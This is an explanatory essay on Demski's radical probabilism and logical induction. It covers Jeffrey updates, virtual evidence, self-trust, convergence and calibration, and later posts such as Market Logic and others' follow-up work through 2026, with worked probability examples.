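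The bookie had to know in advance that the agent would lower its probability for H. If the agent had raised that probability to 0.8 instead, it would have gained 30 cents whenever E was true. Demski considers this a major flaw in the argument, because a bookie with inside information can take money from anyone. A fair Dutch book may use only what the agent knows. The argument therefore applies only to agents who know how they will update. Such agents must follow Bayes' rule if their observations are certain, and must still respect rigidity if they are not.

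A listener at the talk asked about an agent whose updates someone else can predict. Demski agreed that the predictor could take the agent's money, but didn't think this would show that the agent was irrational.

Demski wrote part of the post as a dialogue between Jeffrey and a dogmatic probabilist. The probabilist objects that a theory of rationality should supply a formula for updating, and that any formula is predictable. But under logical uncertainty, an agent may know exactly which program will produce its beliefs tomorrow and still be unable to predict those beliefs without running the program. Similarly, people might decide in advance that if little green men landed in the garden, they would assume they were hallucinating, but they might have no plan for a convincing proof that P = NP except to think hard about it.

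Demski calls changes that violate rigidity fluid updates. For example, suppose a mathematician gives 30% probability to conjectures A and B both being true, 30% to both being false, and 20% to each of the mixed cases. After more thought, but without observing anything new, the mathematician decides that the apparent connection between them was a mistake and gives each of the four cases 25%. A and B each still have probability 50%, but the probability of A conditional on B has fallen from 60% to 50%. Demski says that without logical uncertainty it would be hard to see why anyone should care about such updates, and is impressed that Jeffrey arrived at the idea without it.

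### Uncertain evidence

Jeffrey was more concerned with observations that fall short of certainty. Yablo (2026), in *Fine-Grained Evidence*, discusses Jeffrey's example of a piece of cloth seen by candlelight. Before looking, the observer assigns a probability of 0.30 to green, 0.30 to blue and 0.40 to violet. Afterwards, the probabilities are 0.70, 0.25 and 0.05. Jeffrey doubted that any proposition could capture the experience precisely enough for the observer to condition on it.

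A Jeffrey update handles such cases by keeping rigidity but dropping the demand for certainty. If the probability of A changes to c, then for any other proposition B

Pₙ₊₁(B) = c × Pₙ(B | A) + (1 − c) × Pₙ(B | ¬A)

This is a weighted average of what the agent would believe if A were certainly true and if A were certainly false. When c is 1, the average is a Bayesian update. With three colours, the average has three terms. If the probability that the cloth matches a coat is 0.9 for green, 0.5 for blue and 0.1 for violet, the look by candlelight raises the probability of a match from 0.46 to 0.76.

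Jeffrey updates have the awkward feature that their order matters. Demski's example starts with the probabilities given above for A and B, then moves B to 60% and afterwards A to 60%:

| | A and B | A only | B only | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 30% | 20% | 20% | 30% |
| B moved to 60% | 36% | 16% | 24% | 24% |
| A then moved to 60% | 41.5% | 18.5% | 20.0% | 20.0% |
| Two 3:2 updates instead | 42.9% | 19.0% | 19.0% | 19.0% |

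The starting probabilities are symmetric in A and B, but the two Jeffrey updates break that symmetry. Because A and B are correlated, moving B to 60% also raises A to 52%, so A then needs a smaller adjustment than B did. Reversing the order of the updates would swap the 18.5% and the 20%.

The last row uses virtual evidence, which the computer scientist Judea Pearl recommended over Jeffrey's rule in a 1988 book on probabilistic reasoning. The agent fixes the strength of the evidence instead of the new probability. It acts as if it had seen some E with P(E | B) = 0.6 and P(E | ¬B) = 0.4, multiplies the probability of each case by the matching number, and rescales so that the total is 1. Only the ratio of 3:2 matters, so 0.03 and 0.02 would give the same result. Doing the same for A gives a symmetric result, and the order of the two updates makes no difference because the order of multiplication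 doesn't matter. E is a placeholder, and the agent need not ever have given it a probability.

This is useful for combining the opinions of experts without having to describe their evidence in detail. Suppose an artefact was made either on Earth or by aliens, and the prior odds are 3:1 for Earth. A metallurgist's tests favour Earth by 4:1, while an anthropologist's study of the style favours aliens by 2:1. If the two judgements are independent of each other and of the prior, the odds become 3 × 4 × 1 to 1 × 1 × 2, or 6:1 for Earth.

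### Trusting one's future beliefs

A single fluid update can be almost anything, except that it can't raise a probability from 0. Most of the remaining constraints apply to beliefs over time. One is conservation of expected evidence, which says that an agent's probability for X today should equal the average of the probabilities it expects to have later:

Pₙ(X) = Eₙ[Pₘ(X)], for m > n

Suppose an agent gives X probability 0.7 but on average expects tomorrow's probability to be 0.6. A bookie sells the agent a $1 ticket on X for 70 cents. The bookie also pays the agent 60 cents for a promise to pay y dollars tomorrow, where y is the agent's probability for X at that time. Tomorrow the agent sells the ticket back for y dollars and pays y dollars on the promise, so it loses 10 cents whatever y is. The bookie needs to know only what the agent expects today, so the objection to the Dutch book for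 Bayesian updating doesn't apply.

Strong self-trust is a more demanding condition:

Pₙ(X | Pₘ(X) = y) = y

An agent that learns only that it will later give X probability 0.8 should give X probability 0.8 now. The philosopher Brian Skyrms derived this from a betting argument in *Diachronic Coherence and Radical Probabilism* (2006). One ticket pays $1 if the agent's probability for X tomorrow is 0.8, and another pays $1 if that happens and X is true. Tomorrow, either both tickets will be worthless or the first will be worth $1 and the second 80 cents. The second must therefore cost 80% as much as the first today, or a bookie can profit from the difference. Skyrms assumes that the truth about everything eventually comes out and all bets are settled.

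Demski warns that this condition is slightly too strong. For example, a sentence could be true exactly when its own price on day m is below 0.50. If its price that day is 0.40, the sentence is true, so its probability conditional on that price should be 1, not 0.40. Logical inductors satisfy a weaker condition. Roughly, if they learned that a sentence's later price will be above some level, they would price it at least about that high now.

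Self-trust also raises the question of which future beliefs an agent should trust. Someone who takes a psychedelic drug may have very different beliefs tomorrow, and has no reason to adopt them today. Demski says that a radical probabilist trusts only the results of a "virtuous epistemic process", such as careful thought. A commenter asked how this followed from the axioms, and whether an agent could define virtue so loosely that it trusted whatever it came to believe. Demski conceded that it didn't follow and that the idea needed more work.

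Logical induction makes the idea more definite. A logical inductor comes to trust its own later prices as mathematically defined, but not whatever its computer outputs, since a cosmic ray could corrupt the machine. It need not trust another logical inductor that has run for much longer, at least about sentences that nobody can ever settle. The commenter then pointed out that both people and logical inductors get information from outside, and asked what separates a legitimate influence from a corrupting one. The definition of a logical inductor doesn't answer this question, because it assumes that the theorems the inductor receives are true.

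### Convergence and calibration

Rational beliefs should also settle eventually. If an agent's probability for X falls below 0.4 and rises above 0.6 infinitely often, a trader can repeatedly buy shares in X at 40 cents and sell them at 60, with limited risk and unlimited gains. Logical inductors can't be exploited this way, so their probabilities converge.

Bayesian updating gives no such guarantee when the truth is missing from the agent's hypotheses. Suppose a coin is fair, but an agent considers only two hypotheses, that it lands heads one time in three or two times in three, and gives each probability 1/2. After h heads and t tails, the odds in favour of the second hypothesis are 2^(h−t) to 1. The difference between heads and tails keeps returning to 0, and each time the next toss moves the probability of the second hypothesis from 1/2 to 1/3 or 2/3. When heads are five ahead, that probability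 is about 0.97. It never settles, although the agent would predict better by ignoring the evidence and keeping both hypotheses at 1/2.

The dogmatic probabilist in Demski's dialogue objects that the prior gave no probability to a fair coin, so the agent was certain it would never be in this situation. Jeffrey replies that the real world is never among an agent's hypotheses, because it is too big. Even ideal agents can't have perfect models of a world that contains other agents like them, as when two of them play rock-paper-scissors.

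The dogmatist suggests a better prior, such as Laplace's rule, which predicts heads with probability (h + 1)/(h + t + 2) after h heads and t tails and can learn any fixed bias. Jeffrey proposes a coin that lands heads 5 times, then tails 25 times, then heads 125 times, and so on. The probability that Laplace's rule gives to heads then swings forever between about 0.17 and 0.83. The dogmatist could add that pattern to the prior, and Jeffrey could look for another. Demski doesn't know who would win this exchange, or whether Solomonoff induction converges in the required sense, but suspects that any prior that always converges is either very crude or uncomputable.

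A reader asked whether the problem would remain if the coin's true probability of heads were 0.500001. The Bayesian would then eventually settle on 2/3, so the example depends on the coin being exactly fair. Demski answered that the problem arises in mathematical reasoning without such a coincidence. An ordinary stream of proofs can keep moving a Bayesian's probabilities up and down by substantial amounts, and an opponent who chooses the order of the proofs can make this worse.

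Calibration requires that claims given 80% probability come true about 80% of the time. In a logical inductor, traders enforce this in the long run by betting on any lasting gap between price and frequency. The Bayesian with the two hypotheses also fails this test. Whenever heads are five ahead, it gives the next toss a probability of about 0.66 of landing heads, but the true frequency is one half. Many people who advocate Bayes' rule also check their own calibration, and Demski is surprised that more of them haven't noticed that the rule doesn't provide it.

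### Which bookies count

The arguments for convergence and calibration use traders who can lose money. Logical induction allows this, but a traditional Dutch book requires a sure profit. A trader who buys at 40 cents has no guarantee that the price will ever recover. When a reader raised this objection, Demski agreed that the convergence argument fails in the traditional setting, but pointed to a different proof by Sandy Zabell. Demski didn't know whether calibration holds outside logical induction.

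In the other proof, which Skyrms describes, conservation of expected evidence makes an agent's successive probabilities a martingale, a sequence whose expected next value equals its current value. A standard theorem then implies that they converge, provided the agent must be safe against countably many bets at once. Zabell showed that a version of the result needs only finitely many bets at a time. Skyrms's earlier paper *The structure of radical probabilism* also derives long-run convergence from the requirement that beliefs be coherent over time.

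The martingale theorem guarantees only that beliefs will converge except in cases to which the agent itself gives probability 0, which is weaker than the guarantee in logical induction. The Bayesian with the biased-coin hypotheses meets that standard because it is wrongly certain that its beliefs will settle. Convergence in this sense therefore gives no reason to prefer Jeffrey's view to Bayesian updating. The advantage Demski claims comes from logical induction, whose prices converge whatever theorems or observations arrive.

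In a later exchange, another critic asked how radical probabilism could generalize Bayesianism and yet guarantee more. Demski accepted that this was inconsistent and called the view only "mostly a generalization". The critic also argued that Dutch books explain little, because to decide which bookies are fair, one must already know what an agent could have worked out, and that is most of what a theory of rationality should explain. Demski replied that in logical induction the definition of a fair trader came first and the algorithm soon followed, and that this one definition explains why the algorithm has so many good properties. This defends logical induction well, but the objection still applies to versions of radical probabilism that don't specify how much an agent can compute.

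### Can Bayesians accept all this?

The longest exchange under the post began when a critic accused Demski of attacking a straw man. The critic argued that a Bayesian would claim to be certain only that its inference program had received a message about the cloth, not that the cloth was red. It could then allow for every way the message might be wrong.

The same approach works for virtual evidence. In one of Pearl's examples, a neighbour calls to say that a burglar alarm has gone off. Suppose burglaries have probability 0.01, and the alarm sounds with probability 0.95 if there is a burglary and 0.01 if there isn't. Suppose also that the neighbour is four times as likely to call if the alarm has sounded. Treating the call as an ordinary event, with probability 0.8 after an alarm and 0.2 otherwise, raises the probability of a burglary to about 3.6%. Call probabilities of 0.4 and 0.1 give the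 same answer, as does virtual evidence with a ratio of 4:1.

Demski accepted that any such change can be rewritten as a Bayesian update by adding an event that stands for the update. We could say that the mathematician who decided A and B were unrelated received evidence favouring the two mixed cases over the other two by 3:2. But this ratio comes from comparing the old beliefs with the new ones, so the mathematician couldn't have used it to decide what to believe.

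Logical induction has the same difficulty. On a given day the traders' orders may balance at several sets of prices, and no earlier event with known likelihoods determines which one the algorithm will find. Demski said this was the crux and the everyday examples were only illustrations. The critic largely agreed about logical induction but still thought the everyday examples were unfair to Bayesians. Both seem right, because ordinary uncertain perception gives a Bayesian little trouble in principle, and the case for fluid updates depends mainly on logical uncertainty.

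The dialogue applies the same point to the design of AI systems. The dogmatist would have a system treat sensory data as certain once it crosses a clear boundary, and leave hardware errors to lower-level checks. Jeffrey replies that logical uncertainty makes it hard to separate observations from internal conclusions, so a designer might as well let a teacher supply virtual evidence about anything, including how the system should think. The dogmatist accepts that this could be useful but still hopes for a fully Bayesian treatment.

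### Other accounts of non-rigid updating

Philosophers sympathetic to Jeffrey have also tried to say when Bayesian updating is appropriate. In *Radical probabilism and Bayesian conditioning*, Jeffrey's student Richard Bradley reserves it for cases where experience makes some proposition certain and leaves conditional beliefs unchanged. Skyrms argues that if an agent learns about p and nothing else, its beliefs must change by a Jeffrey update on p. For example, if q has probability 0.9 given p and 0.2 otherwise, then raising p to 0.6 must put q at 0.62. If the agent may have learned something else too, coherence doesn't require it to condition on p, even when p has become certain. Demski's test is whether the agent knows how it will update. It often agrees with Skyrms's test, since someone who thinks for longer usually can't say in advance which propositions the thinking will affect.

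Yablo goes further and argues that rigid updating often gives the wrong answer. Two people each toss a coin, and an observer learns that at least one coin landed heads. Conditioning on this gives two heads a probability of 1/3. But if the observer learned it by seeing the left-hand coin land heads, without knowing whose it was, the probability is 1/2. If the observer sees heads twice and thinks it equally likely that they saw the same coin or different coins, the probability of two heads is 1/2 + 1/2 × 1/2, or 3/4.

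An obvious reply is that the observer should condition on everything it has learned. This works well for the single sighting, where conditioning on "the left-hand coin landed heads" gives exactly 1/2. For the two sightings, Yablo argues more persuasively that a full description would have to include how the coins looked and how much time passed between glances, and that nobody has prior probabilities for all that. Yablo proposes instead that the observer average over the facts it might have been seeing, weighted by how likely each now seems. Unlike Jeffrey, Yablo offers a general rule for non-rigid updates, but the rule takes these weights as given, much as Jeffrey took the new probabilities of the colours.

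Unusually, the rule allows two logically equivalent statements to support different conclusions. Suppose a sprained ankle has a 50% chance of also being broken. A doctor who says "sprained" leaves that chance unchanged. A doctor who says "sprained, or sprained and broken" has said something logically equivalent, but Yablo thinks the chance of a break should rise, perhaps to 75%. The patient can see at once that the statements are equivalent, so this isn't a case of logical uncertainty. Yablo accepts that a Bayesian could condition on the doctor's choice of words, but objects that the patient would need to know beforehand how likely a break was given each thing the doctor might say.

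## Later posts on evidence and reflection, and what became of the programme, 2020 to 2026

### A parable and a proposal about markets

After *Radical Probabilism*, Demski added five posts to *Implications of Logical Induction*. They are about what evidence is, and what a reasoner should think of its own beliefs, if Bayes' rule is optional. *The Bayesian Tyrant* (August 2020) is a parable about a king who governs with the help of a betting market. The king notices a man called the Fool profiting from the market's errors. For example, events priced at 90 cents happen only 85% of the time, so the Fool can sell shares in them for an average gain of 5 cents. To make the market rational, the king orders traders to register their probabilities in advance and change them only by Bayes' rule. Most of them leave. The Fool registers probabilities that depend on the odds the excluded gamblers post on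 a certain tree, and beats the Bayesians who remain. Demski had in mind a reasoner that uses Bayes' rule to decide how far to trust each hypothesis, but lets the hypotheses change their own predictions in other ways. Demski sees no reason why hypotheses that obey Bayes' rule should win, since further thinking can improve the others. The story doesn't prove this, and Demski admits it has little connection with the idea that inspired it.

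*Time Travel Markets for Intellectual Accounting* returns to the problem of old evidence, which is that a market gives a theory no credit for explaining known facts. Demski proposes letting people submit models, meaning formal rules for making predictions, and paying them what each model would have earned by trading from the beginning. Simpler models would start with more money. A reader pointed out that someone could submit a model that merely lists everything that has happened. A list of 20 yes-or-no events might start with 2⁻²⁰ dollars, about a ten-thousandth of a cent. But if the market had priced every event at 50 cents, that sum would have doubled 20 times and reached $1. Demski had expected the tiny starting sum to prevent this, and conceded that the problem was serious. The reader suggested paying models only for later predictions, but Demski replied that this would defeat the purpose.

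### Likelihood and probability

*Probability vs Likelihood* (November 2020) begins with a distinction from Pearl's 1988 book. The likelihood of a hypothesis H given evidence E is the probability of the evidence given the hypothesis:

L(H | E) = P(E | H)

Suppose one person in 1,000 has a disease, and a test is positive for 90% of people who have it and 1% of people who don't. After a positive test, the likelihood of disease is 0.9 and the likelihood of no disease is 0.01. These numbers don't add up to 1, and they take no account of how rare the disease is. Bringing in the prior gives

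P(disease | positive) = (0.9 × 0.001) / (0.9 × 0.001 + 0.01 × 0.999) ≈ 0.08

Demski recommends treating likelihoods and probabilities as different types of quantity. Likelihoods from independent pieces of evidence can be multiplied, but turning the result into a probability requires a prior, which must be counted exactly once.

In the artefact example from *Radical Probabilism*, the prior of 3:1, the metallurgist's 4:1 and the anthropologist's 1:2 multiply to 6:1 in favour of Earth. If both experts start from that prior and report their final odds instead, the metallurgist reports 12:1 and the anthropologist 1.5:1. Multiplying these gives 18:1, which is too high because it counts the prior twice. A listener can divide by 3 to get back to 6:1, but only if they know the experts' prior.

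Pearl kept the two types apart in Bayesian networks, diagrams in which arrows connect variables that depend directly on one another. In the burglary example, an arrow runs from burglary to alarm and another from alarm to the neighbour's call. Probabilities pass down the arrows and likelihoods pass up. The call gives the alarm likelihoods of 0.8 for sounding and 0.2 for silence, which imply these likelihoods one step further up:

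Burglary: 0.95 × 0.8 + 0.05 × 0.2 = 0.77

No burglary: 0.01 × 0.8 + 0.99 × 0.2 = 0.206

Combined with the prior of 0.01, the numbers 0.77 and 0.206 give a burglary a probability of 3.6%, as before. Pearl compared such a network to a group of experts who each understand only their neighbours' subjects. An expert on burglary can use the two numbers without knowing anything about telephone calls. Demski points out that these experts are exchanging virtual evidence. The calculation is still ordinary Bayesian inference, so it is better support for the usefulness of virtual evidence than for the case against Bayes' rule.

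People can also double-count evidence in conversation. Suppose Alice starts with even odds on whether the weather will stay fine, sees evidence that favours it by 4:1, and tells Bob, who nods. If the nod expresses Bob's overall opinion, he may have just adopted hers, which gives her no new evidence. If she treats the nod as separate evidence of the same strength, her odds rise from 4:1 to 16:1 and her probability from 80% to 94%. Demski suggests saying "all things considered" when giving an overall opinion, and "if you hadn't told me that" when giving an opinion that leaves out what one has just heard.

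Demski also has a "pet theory" that some well-known errors come from confusing likelihood with probability. In one experiment, people read a description of a woman called Linda and rate "bank teller and active in the feminist movement" as more probable than "bank teller". It can't be more probable, but it can have a higher likelihood, because the description can fit feminist bank tellers better than bank tellers in general. Suppose 10% of bank tellers are active feminists, and the description fits 10% of those and 1% of the other tellers. The likelihood of "feminist bank teller" is then 0.1, against 0.019 for "bank teller". But the probability that Linda is a feminist bank teller is only about half the probability that she is a bank teller.

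Demski warns that many explanations of this error have failed. A reader also offered a counterexample to the idea that people simply mistake likelihoods for probabilities. People who hear a car alarm don't usually conclude that somebody is stealing the car, even though a theft would explain the alarm very well.

Another reader disputed Demski's description of conspiracy theories as likely but improbable, arguing that such theories rarely predict anything in advance and so shouldn't get credit for fitting the facts. Demski agreed about the early version of a theory, but said that once its supporters have filled in the details to match the facts, it has a high likelihood and a very low prior.

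### What Bayesians assume about their own beliefs

In *Reflective Bayesianism* (April 2021), Demski asks whether a Bayesian reasoner would want to remain one. People who use set theory believe it is consistent, although set theory can't prove this unless it is inconsistent. Demski draws a similar distinction between a simple Bayesian, who follows Bayes' rule, and a reflective Bayesian, who also believes that following it is the right way to reason. That belief needs support from further assumptions.

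The boldest claim is that one's own prior is the best available. A natural argument for this is that an agent expects any other fully specified set of probabilities to score worse than its own. But an agent can know that better probabilities exist without knowing what they are. Suppose it gives a large number a 30% chance of being prime. It expects its own estimate to have a squared error of 0.3 × 0.7² + 0.7 × 0.3², or 0.21. It expects an error of 0 from a reliable program that tests for primes, so it should prefer the program's answer to its own.

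Demski can find no justification for the claim that only observation can improve one's beliefs, unless the reasoner has unlimited computing power. A more modest Bayesian might make this claim while accepting that others know more.

Realizability, the assumption that the truth is among one's hypotheses, gives a stronger guarantee, because an agent that finds the true hypothesis will eventually make optimal decisions. One could defend the assumption by arguing that everything real must be computable, or at least describable in mathematics. Demski once believed the broader claim but now thinks that, if our universe is mathematical, it did not have to be.

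A weaker version requires only that one hypothesis predicts better than the rest, even if none is true. The fair coin from *Radical Probabilism* is a counterexample to this too, because the hypotheses that the chance of heads is one third and two thirds predict equally well. A simple Bayesian can foresee that its beliefs will swing between the two forever. It can prefer to give them equal probabilities, or to add the hypothesis that the coin is fair, but either change would break Bayes' rule.

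The last assumption is that one is calibrated, or can easily become so. On the sequence 0, 1, 0, 1 and so on, an agent that always gives the next digit a 50% chance of being 1 is calibrated even though it misses the pattern. An agent that always says one third is not calibrated. If it sells tickets for 33 cents that pay $1 when the next digit is 1, it loses about 17 cents a ticket on average. It could correct this by watching its own record, without discovering the pattern. Demski finds this a reasonable defence of the assumption, but notes that calibration is computationally difficult in general. The correction also might not be a Bayesian update.

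Demski applies the distinction to updateless decision theory (UDT), in which an agent follows the policy that looks best according to its prior. Such an agent may still want to change how it decides, even though it already follows the policy it considers best. Suppose it has to bet on whether a distant digit of π is even, and will win $1 if it is right. Each fixed bet is worth 50 cents by its current beliefs, while calculating the digit first is worth $1 if the calculation costs nothing. The agent may therefore prefer to become one that thinks for longer, even without knowing how that agent will bet.

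Demski thinks these assumptions influenced early LessWrong in the background, without accusing anyone of openly holding them all. Demski attributes this influence partly to popular summaries that left out the technical conditions in the original arguments. This account is plausible, but Demski supports it from memory and general experience rather than by tracing particular texts.

In the comments, the critic who led Demski to call radical probabilism only "mostly a generalization" also asked what it adds without logical induction. Demski replied that some versions, such as a simplified form of Jeffrey's view, take for granted what an agent could have known, while logical induction specifies this by limiting the traders' computing time. The critic objected that the simplified versions assume something no easier than what they provide. Demski answered that radical probabilism is a "gateway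 drug" because it is easier to explain than logical induction and gives people a reason to look further. That makes it valuable as an introduction, but most of the theory still comes from logical induction.

The critic also doubted that a logical inductor has beliefs about itself, since it can learn to trust the output of a certain program without knowing that it is that program. Demski agreed that this was a real philosophical problem, but thought that research could continue without solving it.

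### Judgements

In *Judgements: Merging Prediction & Evidence* (February 2025), Demski argues that predictions and evidence differ only in degree, and he proposes the word "judgement" for both. Bayesians usually treat them as different things, with predictions coming from an agent and evidence from the world.

The argument begins with the judge who settles bets in a market. Declaring a sentence true has the same effect as offering to buy unlimited shares in it at $1, so the judge is like a trader with unlimited money. A judge with less money would have a smaller effect. Suppose a trader orders 0.4 − p shares at price p, and someone who has seen evidence for the sentence orders w(1 − p). The orders cancel at

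p = (0.4 + w) / (1 + w)

The price is 0.70 when w = 1 and 0.94 when w = 9, and it approaches 1 as w grows. The Bayesian's certain observation is the limit as w goes to infinity, and weaker evidence differs from it only in the size of w. A judge can also be softer by pushing the price towards a value other than 0 or 1.

An ordinary purchase can be both a prediction and evidence. If Alice buys a share at 40 cents and later sells it to Bob at 55, she predicted that the price would rise, and Bob's purchase is evidence that she was right. Her own purchase was also evidence about whether earlier prices had been too low. Demski extends this to the traders of logical induction, whose strategies can change as they think or as they learn about the outside world. A judgement here might be a strategy of buying a share whenever its price falls below 3 cents and selling whenever it rises above 5.

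Demski places traders on a scale from collectors to investors. A collector buys what it considers valuable in itself, while an investor tries to anticipate what others will pay. The deductive process, which supplies the theorems in logical induction, is a pure collector because it pays full price for whatever has been proved and never sells. An "Occam trader", which buys simple sentences because they are simple, is near the collector end. It may profit if they turn out to be true, but it also affects the prices of sentences that nobody can settle.

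A trader with unlimited money could force prices to be anything. The deductive process can safely have unlimited money because it never reverses a judgment, so it only moves money from traders who were wrong to traders who were right. An Occam trader that permanently held a sentence at 5 cents or more might also be safe, but the two couldn't both have unlimited money. If the deductive process refuted the sentence, it would try to push the price to 0 while the Occam trader would try to keep it at 5 cents or more. Demski leaves open which traders are safe in general, and how to measure a trader's place on the scale.

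Philosophical intuitions are Demski's main example of judgements that play both roles. People use them to test theories, but also revise them when they conflict with other intuitions or stronger evidence. A commenter objected that people with different intuitions might disagree for ever, even about questions that seem to have objective answers. In mathematics, proofs eventually correct the traders, but philosophy has nothing comparable to correct intuitions. Logical induction can describe how intuitions become consistent with one another, but it doesn't guarantee that they become true.

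Demski thinks the idea matters for training AI systems. Reinforcement learning works well on mathematical problems, where a system can get reliable feedback. On less precise questions, the feedback may be no more reliable than the reasoning it is supposed to correct. Demski wants systems to treat feedback and reasoning as judgements that can correct each other, but he describes no training method that would achieve this.

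### The logic built into the market

Demski took the market idea further in *Market Logic I* (22 November 2025). He argues that the 2016 paper builds in the result that good reasoners approximate classical probabilities, so its market gives no independent reason to accept classical logic or probability. The paper lets traders bet on every combination of sentences formed with "and", "or" and "not". An earlier draft let them exchange a share in A and a share in not-A for $1. If the two cost 40 and 50 cents, a trader could buy both for 90 cents and gain 10, so such trades would push the prices towards a total of $1.

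Sam Eisenstat has privately worked out a version based on intuitionistic logic, which doesn't assume that every sentence is either true or false. In this version, the prices of a sentence and its negation need not add up to $1, but conditioning on the missing assumption recovers classical probabilities.

Demski wants to find out which logic emerges when none is imposed. He proposes a market in goods of any kind, priced between $0 and $1, and looks for exchanges that can never lose money, whatever the prices. Someone who owns a ticket that pays if tomorrow is cloudy in the morning and rainy should always be willing to swap it for one that pays if it rains. Safe exchanges therefore run in the same direction as logical implication. Selling a share short, which means promising to supply it later, corresponds to negation. The seller has to set aside $1, so at a share price of 30 cents the position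 is worth 70 cents. This matches negation in Łukasiewicz logic, where statements can be partly true. Demski wrote the post quickly and left some of the mathematics unfinished.

*Market Logic II* continued the project the next day. A commenter on it described a market they had designed in 2023, based on the rule P(A) + P(B) = P(A and B) + P(A or B). Its shares pay out in full or not at all, whereas Demski's goods can take any value in between.

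### Work by others

The sequence has little documented uptake outside this small group. LessWrong's list of posts on logical induction had ten entries from 2025 and the first nine months of 2026. Two were Demski's *Market Logic* posts, and five scored 6 points or less, compared with 190 for *Radical Probabilism*. The list is incomplete, since it leaves out *Judgements*.

One of the ten, from April 2025, announces *Infra-Bayesian Decision-Estimation Theory*, a paper published in the Proceedings of Machine Learning Research. Infra-Bayesianism is Kosoy's alternative approach to agents whose hypotheses don't include the truth. A hypothesis is a set of probability distributions, and the agent chooses the action with the best worst-case expected result. For example, one hypothesis might be only that each toss of a coin has a probability of heads somewhere between one third and two thirds. An agent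 that accepts it will pay up to 33 cents for a ticket that pays $1 on heads, and the same for tails. The hypothesis is true of a fair coin, so the agent doesn't have to swing between two false ones. Logical induction also allows incomplete hypotheses, but Kosoy's approach starts from decisions and the guarantees an agent can have about its rewards.

The newest entry, *Two Paths from Logical Induction* (September 2026) by Ashe Vazquez Nuñez, proposes to build directly on the 2016 theory. One path starts from an inductor's ability to predict itself. If a machine carries out some of its predictions, it can learn that certain things happen because it expects them to, and Vazquez Nuñez suggests treating those predictions as actions. But if choice is just uncertainty about what one will do, a logical inductor's choices would disappear, because its beliefs eventually settle.

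The other path concerns the order in which the algorithm lists its traders. Those near the top have more influence on prices, which can make the agent in *Two Major Obstacles for Logical Inductor Decision Theory* keep taking $5 when it could have $10. Vazquez Nuñez reads this as a preference for the $5, which a different order would remove. That may be a useful description of the agent's behaviour, but it doesn't help a designer who wanted an agent that maximizes money.

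Vazquez Nuñez also considers the logical induction criterion too demanding. A trader has enough time on day n to calculate the nth binary digit of π, so the market must eventually price the nth digit correctly by day n. A sensible reasoner with limited time would often say 50%. One possible remedy is to protect the market only against traders that are simple by some measure, which might also make the algorithm easier to approximate. Vazquez Nuñez has not yet found a version that seems well motivated.
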